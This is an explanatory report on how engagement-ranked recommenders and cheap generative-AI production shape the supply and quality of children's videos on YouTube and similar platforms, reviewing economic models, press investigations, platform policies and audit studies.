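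The test is not very convincing. Likes are a form of engagement, so anger may attract likes without the post being any better. The researchers also found positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which they would not regard as gaming. In the personalised feed, the correlation for all posts together was higher than for political posts (0.09) or other posts (0.05) separately. Part of the overall correlation therefore probably comes from political posts being both angrier and more popular.

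The videos that Woods and colleagues coded show a hint of the same pattern, with distracting effects and educational scores both rising slightly over time.

### Making gaming more expensive

*Clickbait vs. Quality* proves that, in its model, if viewers are all alike, the average quality of what they watch falls as gaming the engagement metric takes more effort. Creators need some gaming to win, so when it takes more effort, they have less left for quality.

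In the simple version of the model, two creators compete for an audience worth 6, as in the earlier contest. Neither will spend more than 6, and viewers see the higher-scoring video.

| Cost of a unit of gaming | Average quality watched by adults | Average quality watched by toddlers | Toddlers' videos by the adult's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −12.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | −6.7 |
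| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 | −4.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| More than 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing how they rank content, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game the system. They proved the result only for cases where gaming takes less effort than quality. In the last row gaming takes more effort than quality, so creators stop gaming and average quality returns to 4. A platform may therefore lower quality if it makes gaming slightly harder, but it restores quality if it makes gaming unprofitable.

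Their measure of quality also ignores how much gaming the viewer sits through. Adults in this example get zero utility in every row but the last, because creators push them to the point of leaving. By the adult's measure, toddlers are better off when the cost of gaming is higher, even though quality falls, because their videos contain four units of gaming for every unit of quality. For toddlers, the case for lowering the cost of gaming therefore depends on whether their tolerance means that gaming does them little harm or only that they don't react to it.

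### When ranking by engagement backfires

If the supply of videos is fixed, a recommender gets the most engagement by showing each viewer the most engaging video they will accept. Immorlica and colleagues show that once creators respond to the ranking, ranking purely by quality in some cases produces more engagement than ranking by engagement.

These cases require viewers who differ widely in their tolerance for gaming. Under engagement ranking, a video full of gaming wins the most tolerant viewers and drives the others away. A milder video is acceptable to everyone but loses the tolerant viewers to rivals with more gaming. Each creator can realistically hope to win only one group, so nobody spends more than that group is worth. Under quality ranking, one video can win everybody, so creators compete for the whole audience. In one of the constructions, where gaming is free, the average quality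 watched under quality ranking is two-thirds of what the audience is worth, compared with at most a tenth under engagement ranking if there are ten groups.

Low quality alone does not guarantee low engagement, because gaming raises engagement too. The proof therefore also sets viewers' tolerance as low as possible, so that creators cannot make up for low quality with gaming. When viewers are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. YouTube could have a selfish reason to rank by quality where viewers are fussy and varied, but much less of one for children's video, where toddlers tolerate a great deal.

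Immorlica and colleagues also compare engagement ranking with a recommender that picks at random from the videos a viewer would accept. Random choice leaves viewers better off than engagement ranking when a video made with no effort is worth something to them and all viewers are alike. Suppose a parent's plain recording of a song is worth 1 to a child. Under random choice, no creator gains by adding anything to such a video, so the child gets 1. Under engagement ranking, creators add gaming until it cancels out that 1, and the child gets nothing if gaming takes no effort.

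If effortless videos are worth nothing, engagement ranking and random choice both leave viewers with zero. Differences among viewers can also change which system is better. With two kinds of viewer whose tolerances are fairly close, engagement ranking can do better, probably because tolerant viewers benefit from videos that creators made acceptable to fussier ones. In the worked example, a toddler who watched the adult's video would get 5 − 5/4 = 3.75 by the toddler's own measure, instead of nothing.

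Ranking by quality is an ideal, since a platform usually can't observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a rough version based on viewers' feedback might still be worthwhile, but such feedback is harder to get from toddlers.

### Competing by subject and by volume

Creators also choose what their videos are about. In Acharya and colleagues' model, creators divide their effort among features that a recommender has extracted from viewers' behaviour. Acharya and colleagues prove that at equilibrium each creator concentrates on a single feature. A video that fits a viewer better is more likely to be shown and also holds the viewer for longer, so mixing features always gets less engagement than choosing the best one.

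Creators all make whatever has the greatest total appeal when the recommender chooses videos almost at random, but they divide themselves among different subjects when it nearly always shows each viewer the best match. In the second case, if 600 children liked only toy eggs, 300 liked only trains and 100 liked only lullabies, ten creators could settle into groups of six, three and one.

Strict matching, where the recommender always shows the best match, gave the highest utility in the simulations. But the model treats a viewer's engagement and benefit as the same number, so it can't represent videos that engage viewers without benefiting them. It may be more useful for explaining why videos become similar. A recommender that can't tell a child from a parent on a shared account matches less accurately, and the model then predicts more uniform videos. That could be one reason so many creators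 crowded around Elsa and Spider-Man, although the size of the audience is a simpler explanation. Strict matching also made the simulations less stable. Creators settled on their subjects in 269 of 360 runs with strict matching, and were still switching when the other runs ended.

*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who choose only how often to post, with subject and quality held fixed. In this model, matching videos to viewers more exactly satisfies viewers better but reduces the total number of videos.

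Suppose two creators share an audience worth 100 times the cost of making one video. If the recommender treats their videos alike, each creator's share depends only on how many they post. Each then posts 25 at equilibrium, 50 in total. If the recommender is nine times as likely to show one creator's videos because viewers prefer them, an extra upload gains either creator less. Each posts nine, 18 in total, and viewers see the preferred creator 90% of the time instead of 50%. The general formula for each creator's output, when the recommender favours one of them by a factor of *k*, is

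100*k* / (*k* + 1)²

The researchers, several of whom work at Meta, regard a large supply of content as good for a platform in the long run. They try to balance matching viewers with content against increasing its volume, and find that the recommender should experiment most with viewers who are not very selective. A toddler who watches almost anything may look like such a viewer. But in children's video, more uploads may mean more copies of the same song, which the model cannot count as a loss.

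### Paying creators in attention

A platform can also use its recommendations to motivate creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising and can promise creators larger audiences for better videos. A larger audience motivates a creator to work harder, and everyone who watches benefits. The platform may therefore show people some videos that are not worth their time, because their views help motivate creators to make better videos.

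In this model, the platform gives a creator either a large audience or none, because creators make better videos when they expect more viewers. Suppose a creator who expects 100 viewers makes a video worth 1 cent to each of them, one who expects 1,000 makes a video worth 10 cents to each, and watching takes 5 cents' worth of a viewer's time. Each viewer would lose 4 cents in an audience of 100 and gain 5 cents in an audience of 1,000. Chen and colleagues call the jump from no audience to a large one an "attention cliff".

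In the model, advertising distorts recommendations because the platform doesn't know exactly how much each viewer values quality. If it did, it could show each viewer just enough advertisements to absorb the benefit, and would make the same recommendations as someone who cared only about viewers. Without that knowledge, it captures only part of what viewers gain from better videos. It then rewards creators with less exposure than would be best for viewers, excludes more of the less able creators, and may abandon subjects with small audiences.

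When the platform can also pay cash, it reserves cash for the most able creators, provided that extra exposure is worth less to creators as their audience grows. If advertising becomes less profitable, for instance because of legal limits on targeting, the platform relies more on exposure to reward creators and shows more people videos they don't want. This prediction is relevant to the children's rules of 2020, but studies of those rules did not measure how well recommendations suited children. YouTube shares advertising income by a fixed formula, so it has less freedom than the platform in the model.

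Chen and colleagues assume that the platform can see a video's quality, and compare this to how real platforms infer quality from engagement in trials. If YouTube infers quality that way, its promise of a larger audience also rewards creators for gaming engagement, and viewers may not get the benefits the model predicts.

### How well do the models fit children's video?

Immorlica and colleagues' basic account fits children's video well. Creators can raise engagement with less effort by gaming than by improving a video. Viewers' willingness to leave limits how much creators game, and this limit is looser for toddlers than for adults. The theorems about viewers' welfare fit less well. The model uses the same number for whether viewers leave and how much they benefit, and assumes that they know it without error, so a viewer can never do worse than zero. That guarantee does not cover a toddler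 who keeps watching a video worth −6 by the adult's measure.

Parents can restore the limit by turning videos off. As an invented example, suppose a creator with no rivals can win an audience worth 6. The cheapest video that appeals only to toddlers costs 3.6, leaving a profit of 2.4. If parents in 40% of homes turn it off, income falls to 3.6 and the profit disappears. The creator would then do just as well with a video that parents accept, which costs 6 and also makes no profit. Parents could therefore influence what creators make without supervising every home, and children whose parents are in another room would benefit too.

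The assumption that each creator makes one video is a bigger problem. Studios such as the Vietnamese one made videos in bulk, and once a studio has its characters, movements and music, each new video costs far less than the first. A model in which every creator pays the full cost of a single video cannot predict what happens when a few creators supply most of the videos.

Zhu and colleagues study when new creators join a platform. If creators shared a fixed pool of money and anyone could keep joining, each would earn less and less, so average quality would fall towards zero. When the platform pays by rank, competition among existing creators can prevent this, because newcomers cannot expect a profit. When it pays in proportion to quality, entry depends on how cheaply a newcomer can make very low-quality content. YouTube's division of advertising income is closer to proportional pay, so it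 is more exposed to cheap production. Zhu and colleagues show that entry fees can raise quality if the platform adds them to creators' rewards. However, "quality" in their model can be read as the chance that a viewer engages, so it may include gaming the algorithm.

When videos are cheap to make, a recommender can also get worse at finding good ones. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) models a platform that shows each new video to 100 people and promotes the successful ones to trials with 500 and then 2,500. Viewers have limited time for trials, so when more videos arrive, each gets fewer trial viewers and luck matters more. In the paper's example, 5% of new videos are good at the start. If added mediocre videos raise the total tenfold, only about 12% of the videos that reach the top are good. If creators tune the added videos to just pass the trials, tripling the total lowers that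 share to about 7%.

Zou and Xu chose the numbers for illustration. When they changed one setting at a time, good videos became a minority at the top after the supply had grown by three to forty times. Their model also assumes viewers finish good videos more often than mediocre ones. That difference is probably smaller with toddlers, so each trial would reveal less about a video's quality, and a smaller increase in cheaply made videos could have the same effect.

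## How has generative AI changed the supply of children's videos?

In 2017 a man connected with the Vietnamese cartoon channel Super Zeus TV said about 100 people were producing its videos. By 2026 one person could publish dozens of children's cartoons a day with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video from a written instruction. AI slop is the common name for low-quality material mass-produced this way for views.

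### From a prompt to an upload

Sierra Boone's company makes *The Naptime Show* for children aged two to six. For each episode, her team researches the subject, writes and edits a script, places props, reads the script aloud together, films, edits and promotes the result. Boone described this process in Sullivan's *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026), an investigation by the education news site The 74 and *Mother Jones* magazine. Some programmes take much longer to make. David Lowenstein, a former executive at PBS Kids, the children's service of American public television, said in the Brookings panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026) that an 11-minute story can involve months of research, as well as testing with children.

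AI channels automate nearly all of these steps. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (Zhang [张], 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by Spain's *El País*, describes the process: a language model writes the script, an image or video model makes the scenes, and other programs generate the voices, compose the music and automatically upload the video. Carla Engelbrecht, who has developed digital products for *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids, told Sullivan that creators often use AI to choose the themes as well. Many of their channels are "faceless", meaning the creator stays anonymous and never appears on camera.

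AI video generators are recent. In February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, which could turn a written description into a clip of up to 60 seconds. That June, the Chinese company behind Kling released a model that animates a picture of a character, according to *被AI“邪典”投喂的一代，儿童动画变成了“毒药”*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) lists PixVerse, Media.io and Grok among the services creators now use. Each lets people make a limited number of videos for free or during a trial before they have to pay.

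Reporters have documented how many videos these channels post much better than they have documented the channels' costs. Sullivan found that Jo Jo Funland, a channel of nursery songs, had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months. *El País* found a road-safety channel, created on 5 April 2025, with more than 4,000 videos.

| Channel | Period | Videos on YouTube | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
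| Sesame Street | 20 years | about 3,900 | 0.5 |
| Road-safety channel | about 13 months | over 4,000 | about 10 |
| Jo Jo Funland | 7 months | over 10,000 | about 50 |

Fifty videos a day is about one every 29 minutes, around the clock. The comparison slightly overstates the AI channels' relative output, because Sesame Street has also made thousands of television episodes, but it gives a fair idea of how much faster videos are now made.

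### A trade in tutorials

Creators can also learn the method on YouTube. In one video that Sullivan found, which had more than 335,000 views, a popular creator promised that AI cartoons for young children would produce "many millionaires" and that beginners could make the cartoons in minutes from a simple prompt. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky told the Brookings panel about similar tutorials, in which creators advised others to make children's videos "at scale and something will trend".

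Mintz and Bozzi (2025, *Slop for Kids*) came across this trade while looking for something else. They searched YouTube in English and Portuguese for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children. Keyword filters narrowed roughly 17,000 results to 676 English and 585 Portuguese videos that were probably tutorials, many of which promised easy money. The Portuguese tutorials typically had more views, which the researchers link to the appeal of success stories in that market.

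A tutorial speeds up copying, because a newcomer no longer has to study retention curves to learn what holds a child's attention. Its maker earns from views even if no viewer makes money by following the advice. The journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, says most slop producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where YouTube income can exceed the median wage.

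### Counting the videos

The most widely quoted measurement comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software and benefits from the publicity. In October 2025, Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts. They classified 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", a looser label for compulsive, nonsensical videos often made with AI.

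Kapwing tested one account once and did not set it up to imitate a child. Later reports often overstated the result. Sullivan applied the 21% to YouTube's feed in general, and Net Influencer described the brainrot as "a further" 33%, although the two groups can overlap.

Kapwing also examined the 100 top trending channels in every country. Of these 15,000 channels, 278 (under 2%) showed AI slop, and they had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot. Kapwing took its income estimates from Social Blade, a site that bases them on views, so a channel without advertising would earn far less than its estimate. Gioino (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* that, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, top slop channels aimed at children earn over $4.25 million a year. That figure appears to come from Kapwing's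 estimate for a single channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which it matches almost exactly. The channel features a realistic monkey in comic situations, and Kapwing does not describe it as a children's channel.

In May 2026 Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counts 294 slop videos among the first 500 (59%), though one of its headings gives the share as one in three. Staff also checked 2,000 videos on the pages for popular children's hashtags and classed 57.4% as slop. The share was 97 out of 100 for #cartoonkids, about one in ten for #babytok, and under 2% on the music and fashion pages. The hashtag pages show what TikTok features under a hashtag, not what it recommends to a child, but the gap between cartoons and fashion is too large to be explained by careless counting.

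Mintz and Bozzi's academic study is smaller and more careful. They kept videos that passed a minimum number of views, narrowed the list using the "made for kids" label, and watched the remaining 522 themselves. They found 194 AI-generated children's videos in English and 34 in Portuguese, mostly nursery rhymes and lullabies. Half had fewer than about 2,500 views. The search relied on videos that mention AI, so it would have missed creators who did not mention using it. The data also end before the rapid growth of 2025. By July of that year, nine of the world's 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI videos, according to Bharadia (2025), in *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say*.

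Rachel Franz of Fairplay told the Brookings panel that 40% of the videos YouTube recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated material. The figure comes from a single 15-minute session run by the New York Times. The reporters reviewed more than 1,000 videos in all, according to *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of their article in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

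*YouTube's AI Algorithms Flood Children's Feeds with Harmful AI-Generated Videos* is an entry in a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to its AI-written summary, which is based on press investigations, YouTube's recommender "systematically promotes" these videos. The reporters showed that a toddler's viewing can lead to many of them, but could not show whether YouTube favours them over other videos or simply has a great many.

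### Lessons with mistakes in them

A cartoon on Jo Jo Funland is presented as teaching children about riding in a car. Its two characters sing "Red means stop, and green means right" while sitting in the front row without seat belts, and later walk down the middle of a road with cars behind them. Sullivan's article also describes a baby eating whole grapes, which are a choking hazard, and honey, which can cause a dangerous form of food poisoning in infants. A song about the American states has captions such as "Conmecticut" and "Louggisslia". The mistakes sometimes start halfway through, so a parent who checks only the first few seconds would miss them.

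Other videos break physical rules. In the road-safety videos that *El País* examined, a child crossing the street turns into a balloon and floats away. In another clip, a wolf cub hatches from an egg, followed by a tiger and a goat. Franz worries that preschoolers, who are still learning by observation how balls roll and where animals come from, may treat such scenes as information.

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote that carried both AI-related and child-related tags. Three specialists in child education marked each video for 26 possible risks to children aged about three to six. The most common risks included distorted bodies, errors about how bodies work, dangerous behaviour, missing safety warnings and confused logic. Sensitive subjects and discrimination were rare. The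 team picked the videos by hand to test reviewing software, so the results do not show how often a child would meet each problem. They also excluded videos with very poor picture quality, which may have removed some of the worst.

Some of these errors, such as the horse with two extra arms, are software failures and should become rarer as video models improve. The grapes and the missing seat belts are harder to fix, because the picture can be perfect and still show something dangerous, so a person has to spot the danger.

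### What is known about effects

Children have always watched cartoons in which animals talk and characters walk off cliffs unharmed. McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that the risk lies in improbable actions that look realistic, because children may adjust their idea of what is normal to include them. Given the research on the video deficit, a one-year-old who learns little from a good video probably also learns little false biology from a bad one. A four-year-old learns more from video and so is at greater risk, particularly from a video presented as a lesson.

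No published study appears to have tested these ideas with AI videos. Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago, has spoken of "toddler AI misinformation at an industrial scale", a warning based on what is known about early brain development. The developmental psychologist Rachel Barr said there were still few studies of how even ordinary short videos affect young children.

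Pugnana's essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology is decent evidence that violent AI clips exist and get past TikTok's ban on gore, but it is no evidence of cognitive decline. Three researchers at an Italian centre for the study of terrorism wrote it after monitoring TikTok, where they found clips in which a carrot saws up a potato, or a "Carrot Khalifah" imitates Islamic State propaganda. They suggested that such clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting". In August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* attributed its headline claim to the essay, which it called a new study. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* pointed out that the essay involved no children, no cognitive tests and no control group.

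Exposure to low-quality AI videos may also differ by race. Radesky described unpublished work in which the videos in Black families' YouTube histories had the lowest average quality scores and those in white families' histories the highest. Her group had not yet checked whether AI videos follow the same pattern.

### Why volume pays

Most AI children's videos attract few viewers, but a creator who makes them cheaply enough needs only an occasional success. Suppose one upload in 1,000 becomes a hit that earns $5,000, and the rest earn nothing. The average upload then brings in

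$5,000 / 1,000 = $5

A costume skit that costs $300 to make would lose $295 on average, while an AI cartoon that costs $1 would gain $4. A creator who uploads 10,000 of the cartoons can expect ten hits and a profit of about $40,000, with about a one in 22,000 chance of getting no hits. If a good writer could triple the odds of a hit, average revenue would rise by $10 per video, so hiring the writer would make sense only for a fee below that.

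These numbers are invented, but the real distribution is at least as lopsided. In Mintz and Bozzi's sample, the median video had around 2,500 views, while one Portuguese nursery rhyme had 39 million, about 15,600 times as many.

Producing more videos also lets creators run more experiments. Zhang reports that some accounts keep trying different covers, characters and combinations of images, and keep whatever draws the most views. Earlier creators adapted in the same way, but much more slowly. A channel that posts weekly gets 52 results a year, while one that posts 50 videos a day gets as many in about 25 hours. The creator in effect does part of the recommender's selection before uploading the next batch, using the same proxy. Some of the videos that creators copy will have done well only by luck.

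Once software does the drawing and singing, checking the videos becomes one of the largest tasks left. If Jo Jo Funland's videos lasted three minutes each, watching a day's output once would take two and a half hours. A creator who skips this loses almost nothing, because toddlers do not stop watching when the captions are wrong. This probably explains "green means right" better than any wish to mislead.

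A channel can reach a large audience with relatively few videos. According to Kapwing, the South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom reached 2.02 billion views with 140 videos, an average of about 14 million each. The channel still relied on repeating a formula, and most of its videos show cute pets defeating wild animals. Its makers may also have abandoned unsuccessful channels, which would not appear in a list of successful ones.

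Slop can hurt careful creators even if no child ever sees a dangerous video. A feed shows a limited number of videos, and Radesky argues that slop takes views from people who have worked hard on something better. How many views it takes is unknown.

### Careful creators use AI too

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, has compared generative AI to the synthesizer and says a video's worth does not depend on how much of it AI made. His argument has some merit, because many parents and teachers lack the animation skills of the father who animated a rhyme for his daughter in 2013 and later founded ChuChu TV. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who taught four- to eight-year-olds at a Montessori school in Pakistan, now makes AI sing-along videos full-time for her channel, Suno Kids TV. When The New York Times asked whether the effects might distract children, she replied, correctly, that children's television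 had relied on visual effects for years.

Lowenstein told the Brookings panel that AI could translate good programmes into dozens of languages, adapt stories to a child's reading level, make them accessible to children with disabilities and speed up early drafts. Engelbrecht uses AI in her own work and is building a tool to detect slop, so she has a stake in both sides of the argument. She supports labels but fears they would penalise people who use AI thoughtfully.

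AI cuts the cost of drawing much more than the cost of research or testing with children. Imagine a careful episode that costs $2,000 to animate and $1,000 to research and test, and a careless skit that costs $300. If AI reduces the animation to $50 and the skit to $1, the episode's total cost falls to $1,050, about a third of what it was. But the episode now costs as much as 1,050 skits, up from ten. Good small creators can therefore make more videos than before and still supply a shrinking share of the total.

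### YouTube's response

YouTube has again relied mainly on withholding payment. On 15 July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content", meaning mass-produced or repetitive videos. YouTube called this a minor update and said such videos had never qualified for income. A clarification that took effect on 16 July 2026 covers repetitive AI videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, but does not ban AI videos, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Net Influencer reported that the rule applies whatever tool the creator used, and that a suspended creator has 21 days to appeal and may reapply after 90.

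YouTube also says in its *Best practices for kids & family content* that it raises high-quality "made for kids" videos in its recommendations and may suspend the income of channels that focus on low-quality ones. This policy is one of the few public signs that the recommender ranks children's videos by something other than engagement, though outsiders cannot tell how much difference it makes.

The threshold is due to double to 8,000 viewing hours in February 2027. This will do little to stop a channel with 10,000 videos, which would need an average of only 48 minutes of viewing per video over the year. A channel with 20 carefully made videos would need an average of 400 hours per video.

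YouTube also deletes some channels. In January 2026 it closed 16, which had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). That is about 7% of the views Kapwing attributed to its 278 slop channels, though the two lists may not match. After The New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, it removed all five from its Partner Program and barred them from YouTube Kids. It closed seven channels after Sullivan's article.

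Franz calls this a "Band-Aid approach". In April 2026 Fairplay sent YouTube and Google an open letter, backed by more than 200 groups and experts, urging YouTube to label all AI videos, ban AI-generated "made for kids" videos across the site, stop recommending AI videos to anyone under 18, and end its investment in AI videos for children. Google's AI Futures Fund backs Animaj, a children's studio that uses AI. A total ban would also apply to people like Hassan, and YouTube would have to identify every AI cartoon to enforce it.

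YouTube already limits AI videos on YouTube Kids to what its spokesman called "a small set of high-quality channels", and it is developing labels for the app. Sullivan did not find any of the videos she reviewed in the app, but The New York Times found three hyperrealistic AI videos there, which YouTube then removed. In December 2025, the OECD's *AI-Generated Videos on YouTube Kids Raise Alarms Over Child Development Harm* (2025), again an AI-written summary of press reports, had described such videos as widespread in the app.

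On its main site, YouTube requires creators to disclose AI use when a video looks realistic. *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempted "clearly unrealistic" material, such as animation. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop adults from mistaking a fake speech for a real one, but it also covers most AI videos for small children. In May 2026 YouTube moved the labels for realistic AI videos to a more visible place and began to detect AI videos automatically. For animation, it still puts any disclosure in the expanded description, which a parent has to open. According to *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, disclosure doesn't reduce a video's audience or its eligibility for income, so labels give creators no reason to change what they make.

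YouTube has also begun to ask viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Constantin reports doubts about the accuracy of the answers and about whether Google will use them to train its own video models. Toddlers can't answer the survey, so any ratings of nursery rhymes will come from older viewers. Creators who make faceless videos entirely by hand complain that YouTube's efforts against AI slop are reducing their views. This is hard to prove because they can't see why the recommender ranks their videos lower. It is plausible, though, since software can recognise anonymity and a repeated format more easily than carelessness.

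### Similar videos in China

TMTPost describes a mother in China who let her young daughter search for clips on a tablet while the animated film *Ne Zha 2* was in cinemas. The girl soon said she was frightened. The tablet was playing a clip of Ne Zha, a boy hero of Chinese legend, with a bloody blade and sinister music. The clip was tagged as early education for ages three to six.

The article says companies that manage online creators have set up production lines for such clips. They choose a theme, generate many videos with AI and spread them across a network of accounts. They avoid filters by misspelling names, for instance by changing one character in the Chinese for "Elsa". When a plain clip stops attracting views, they add bullying, then horror. Characters from one popular series of nonsense clips have become figurines and building-block sets, which gives the makers income beyond advertising.

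In early 2026 China's broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign against AI-altered videos, including disturbing versions of children's favorite cartoon characters, and then made the checks routine. By August, platforms had removed about 400,000 items and muted or banned 1,030 accounts. TMTPost treats these figures as proof of how many AI cartoons there were, but they cover violations involving minors in general. Makers who can produce a new series in an afternoon lose little when a platform deletes an old one. The campaign cleared away a series about adulterous fruit, for example, but a version with adulterous fast food soon replaced it.

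### Cheaper videos, much the same recommender

Elsagate left it unclear whether YouTube's software or the people making videos had changed more. The years after 2023 are more informative, because the cost of producing a cartoon fell sharply while the recommender, as far as outsiders can tell, changed only gradually. YouTube has adopted larger models and adjusts the system constantly, but in 2026 Beaupré still described it as weighing clicks, viewing time and signs of satisfaction. Similar videos spread on TikTok and on Chinese platforms, which use their own recommenders. The most obvious thing all these platforms had in common was falling production costs.

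The steady recommender still mattered because it gave unknown channels an audience and let them earn from it. Cheap tools alone would not give anyone a reason to post 50 nursery songs a day. The period suggests that a reward can stay the same for years and draw a very different supply of videos once responding to it becomes easier. Creators may also respond in ways that models of competition between them leave out, such as posting many videos. Immorlica and colleagues' prediction that easier gaming can improve quality, for example, assumes one video per creator.

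The effect of generative AI on the supply of children's videos is hard to separate from the growth of YouTube Shorts over the same years, especially since AI tools that make brief clips suit the Shorts feed. YouTube also tightened its rules as the supply grew, which would make the increase look smaller than it was.

A simple ratio would say more about the recommender's part:

share of recommendations that are AI videos / share of uploads that are AI videos

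Kapwing's finding that 21% of the Shorts shown to new viewers were AI-generated doesn't establish whether YouTube favors AI videos, because that also depends on their share of uploads. If they make up a tenth of uploads, YouTube is showing them about twice as often as that share would predict, but if they make up three-fifths, it is showing them only about a third as often. Kapwing says only Google can tell which is true. With the detection software it introduced in May 2026, YouTube could now estimate both shares for "made for kids" videos and publish them.

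## How much of the harm comes from the recommender and how much from creators?

If YouTube published the share of AI videos among its uploads and among its recommendations, parents could see whether the recommender favours such videos. They still wouldn't know how much worse off their children are because of it, or whether YouTube would do more good by changing the recommender or by changing what creators gain from each kind of video. Answering those questions requires comparing what children watch now with what they would have watched under different conditions, and the answers depend on which conditions are chosen.

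### Two ways to divide the same loss

In an invented example, a small child could watch any of three videos. Each has a score out of ten for its value to the child and another for engagement.

| Video | Value | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

A recommender that could measure value would show A, and the child would get 8 points of value. A recommender that picks by engagement shows B, which gives the child 5, a selection loss of 3 points. A creator then studies B's success and uploads video D, which scores 10 for engagement and 1 for value. The recommender switches to D, and the child loses another 4 points, the adaptation loss. On this account, creators caused 4 of the 7 lost points, or 57%.

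The calculation could just as well begin with the creators. If the same creator uploads D while the recommender still picks by value, the recommender keeps showing A and the child loses nothing. If the recommender then switches to picking by engagement, the value to the child drops from 8 to 1, and all 7 points count as selection loss.

| What the child gets | Fixed supply (A, B, C) | Adapted supply (A, B, C, D) |
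|---|---|---|
| Recommender picks by value | 8 | 8 |
| Recommender picks by engagement | 5 | 1 |

Both calculations start at the top left of the table and finish at the bottom right, but they pass through different corners. D does harm only when a recommender promotes it, so the creator and the recommender jointly cause its 4 points of harm. Each calculation assigns those points to whichever of the two changes second.

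Averaging the two routes gives 5 points to the recommender and 2 to creators. Game theorists share out jointly earned money this way. It is a reasonable convention for dividing credit or blame, but the averages do not predict the effect of any change YouTube might make.

The result changes if A's maker gives up because hardly anyone sees A, leaving only B, C and D. The recommender that picks by engagement still goes from B to D, so if we count the recommender's change first, it still accounts for 3 points of harm and the creators' change for 4. If we count the creators' change first, the recommender that picks by value can no longer offer anything better than B. The change in supply then lowers the value by 3 points (from 8 to 5), and the switch to engagement lowers it by 4 (from 5 to 1).

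Adding a bad video can never hurt a child whose recommender picks by value, because the best video is still available. Losing a good video lowers the value of the best one any recommender could offer. A child whose recommender was already ignoring A won't notice the loss at first, but if YouTube later repairs the recommender, that child will get a value of 5 instead of 8 until somebody makes another video as good as A. A better recommender could therefore undo the harm in a day if creators have only added junk, but recovery could take years if careful makers have closed down.

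These shares are also a poor guide to blame. D's maker was responding to a reward that the recommender offered, and a recommender that picked by value would probably discourage creators from making such videos, as well as hide them. YouTube's ranking affects children immediately through the videos it picks, and again some months later through the videos creators make in response.

### Which studies measure which loss

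When researchers change a few people's feeds or send simulated viewers to YouTube, creators don't notice, so the stock of videos stays as it is, already adapted to the recommender. At best, such a study measures the selection loss in the right-hand column of the table. In the example, that loss is 7 points, rather than the 3 points that the same recommender caused before D existed.

No platform has a recommender that picks by value, so researchers compare the real one with something they can run, such as a random feed. In the example, a random pick from A, B and C is worth 5 on average, the same as the engagement pick, so an experiment would find no harm. Once D arrives, the random pick is worth 4 and the engagement pick 1, and the experiment finds a harm of 3. If nine more creators then upload copies of D because the recommender rewards it, a random pick from the 13 videos is worth about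 1.9. The measured harm falls to about 0.9, which makes the recommender look almost harmless, even though its pick is still worth only 1.

| Research design | What changes | What stays the same | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with simulated viewers | Nothing | Recommender and stock | How often viewers meet bad videos, but neither loss |
| Simulated viewers compared with real ones, or a randomized feed | How a few viewers get their videos | Today's stock | Selection loss from an adapted supply |
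| Rule change that hits some creators | Creators' incentives | Roughly, the ranking | Adaptation |
| New ranking for a whole platform | Recommender, then stock | Nothing | Both losses together, after a delay |

The study of the "made for kids" rules belongs in the third row, and the audits of children's recommendations belong in the first.

### Studies that hold supply fixed

The largest audit of YouTube's recommendations, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), concerned politics. The researchers trained 100,000 simulated viewers by having each watch 100 videos of a single political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then had them follow the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic supplied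 1.2% of the recommendations at the first step, and their share peaked at 2.5% at the tenth. Still, 36.1% of the simulated viewers came across at least one such recommendation. Haroon and colleagues point out that their viewers always followed the suggestions, so the results show what would happen to people who did the same. The audit cannot show what those people would have watched without the recommender.

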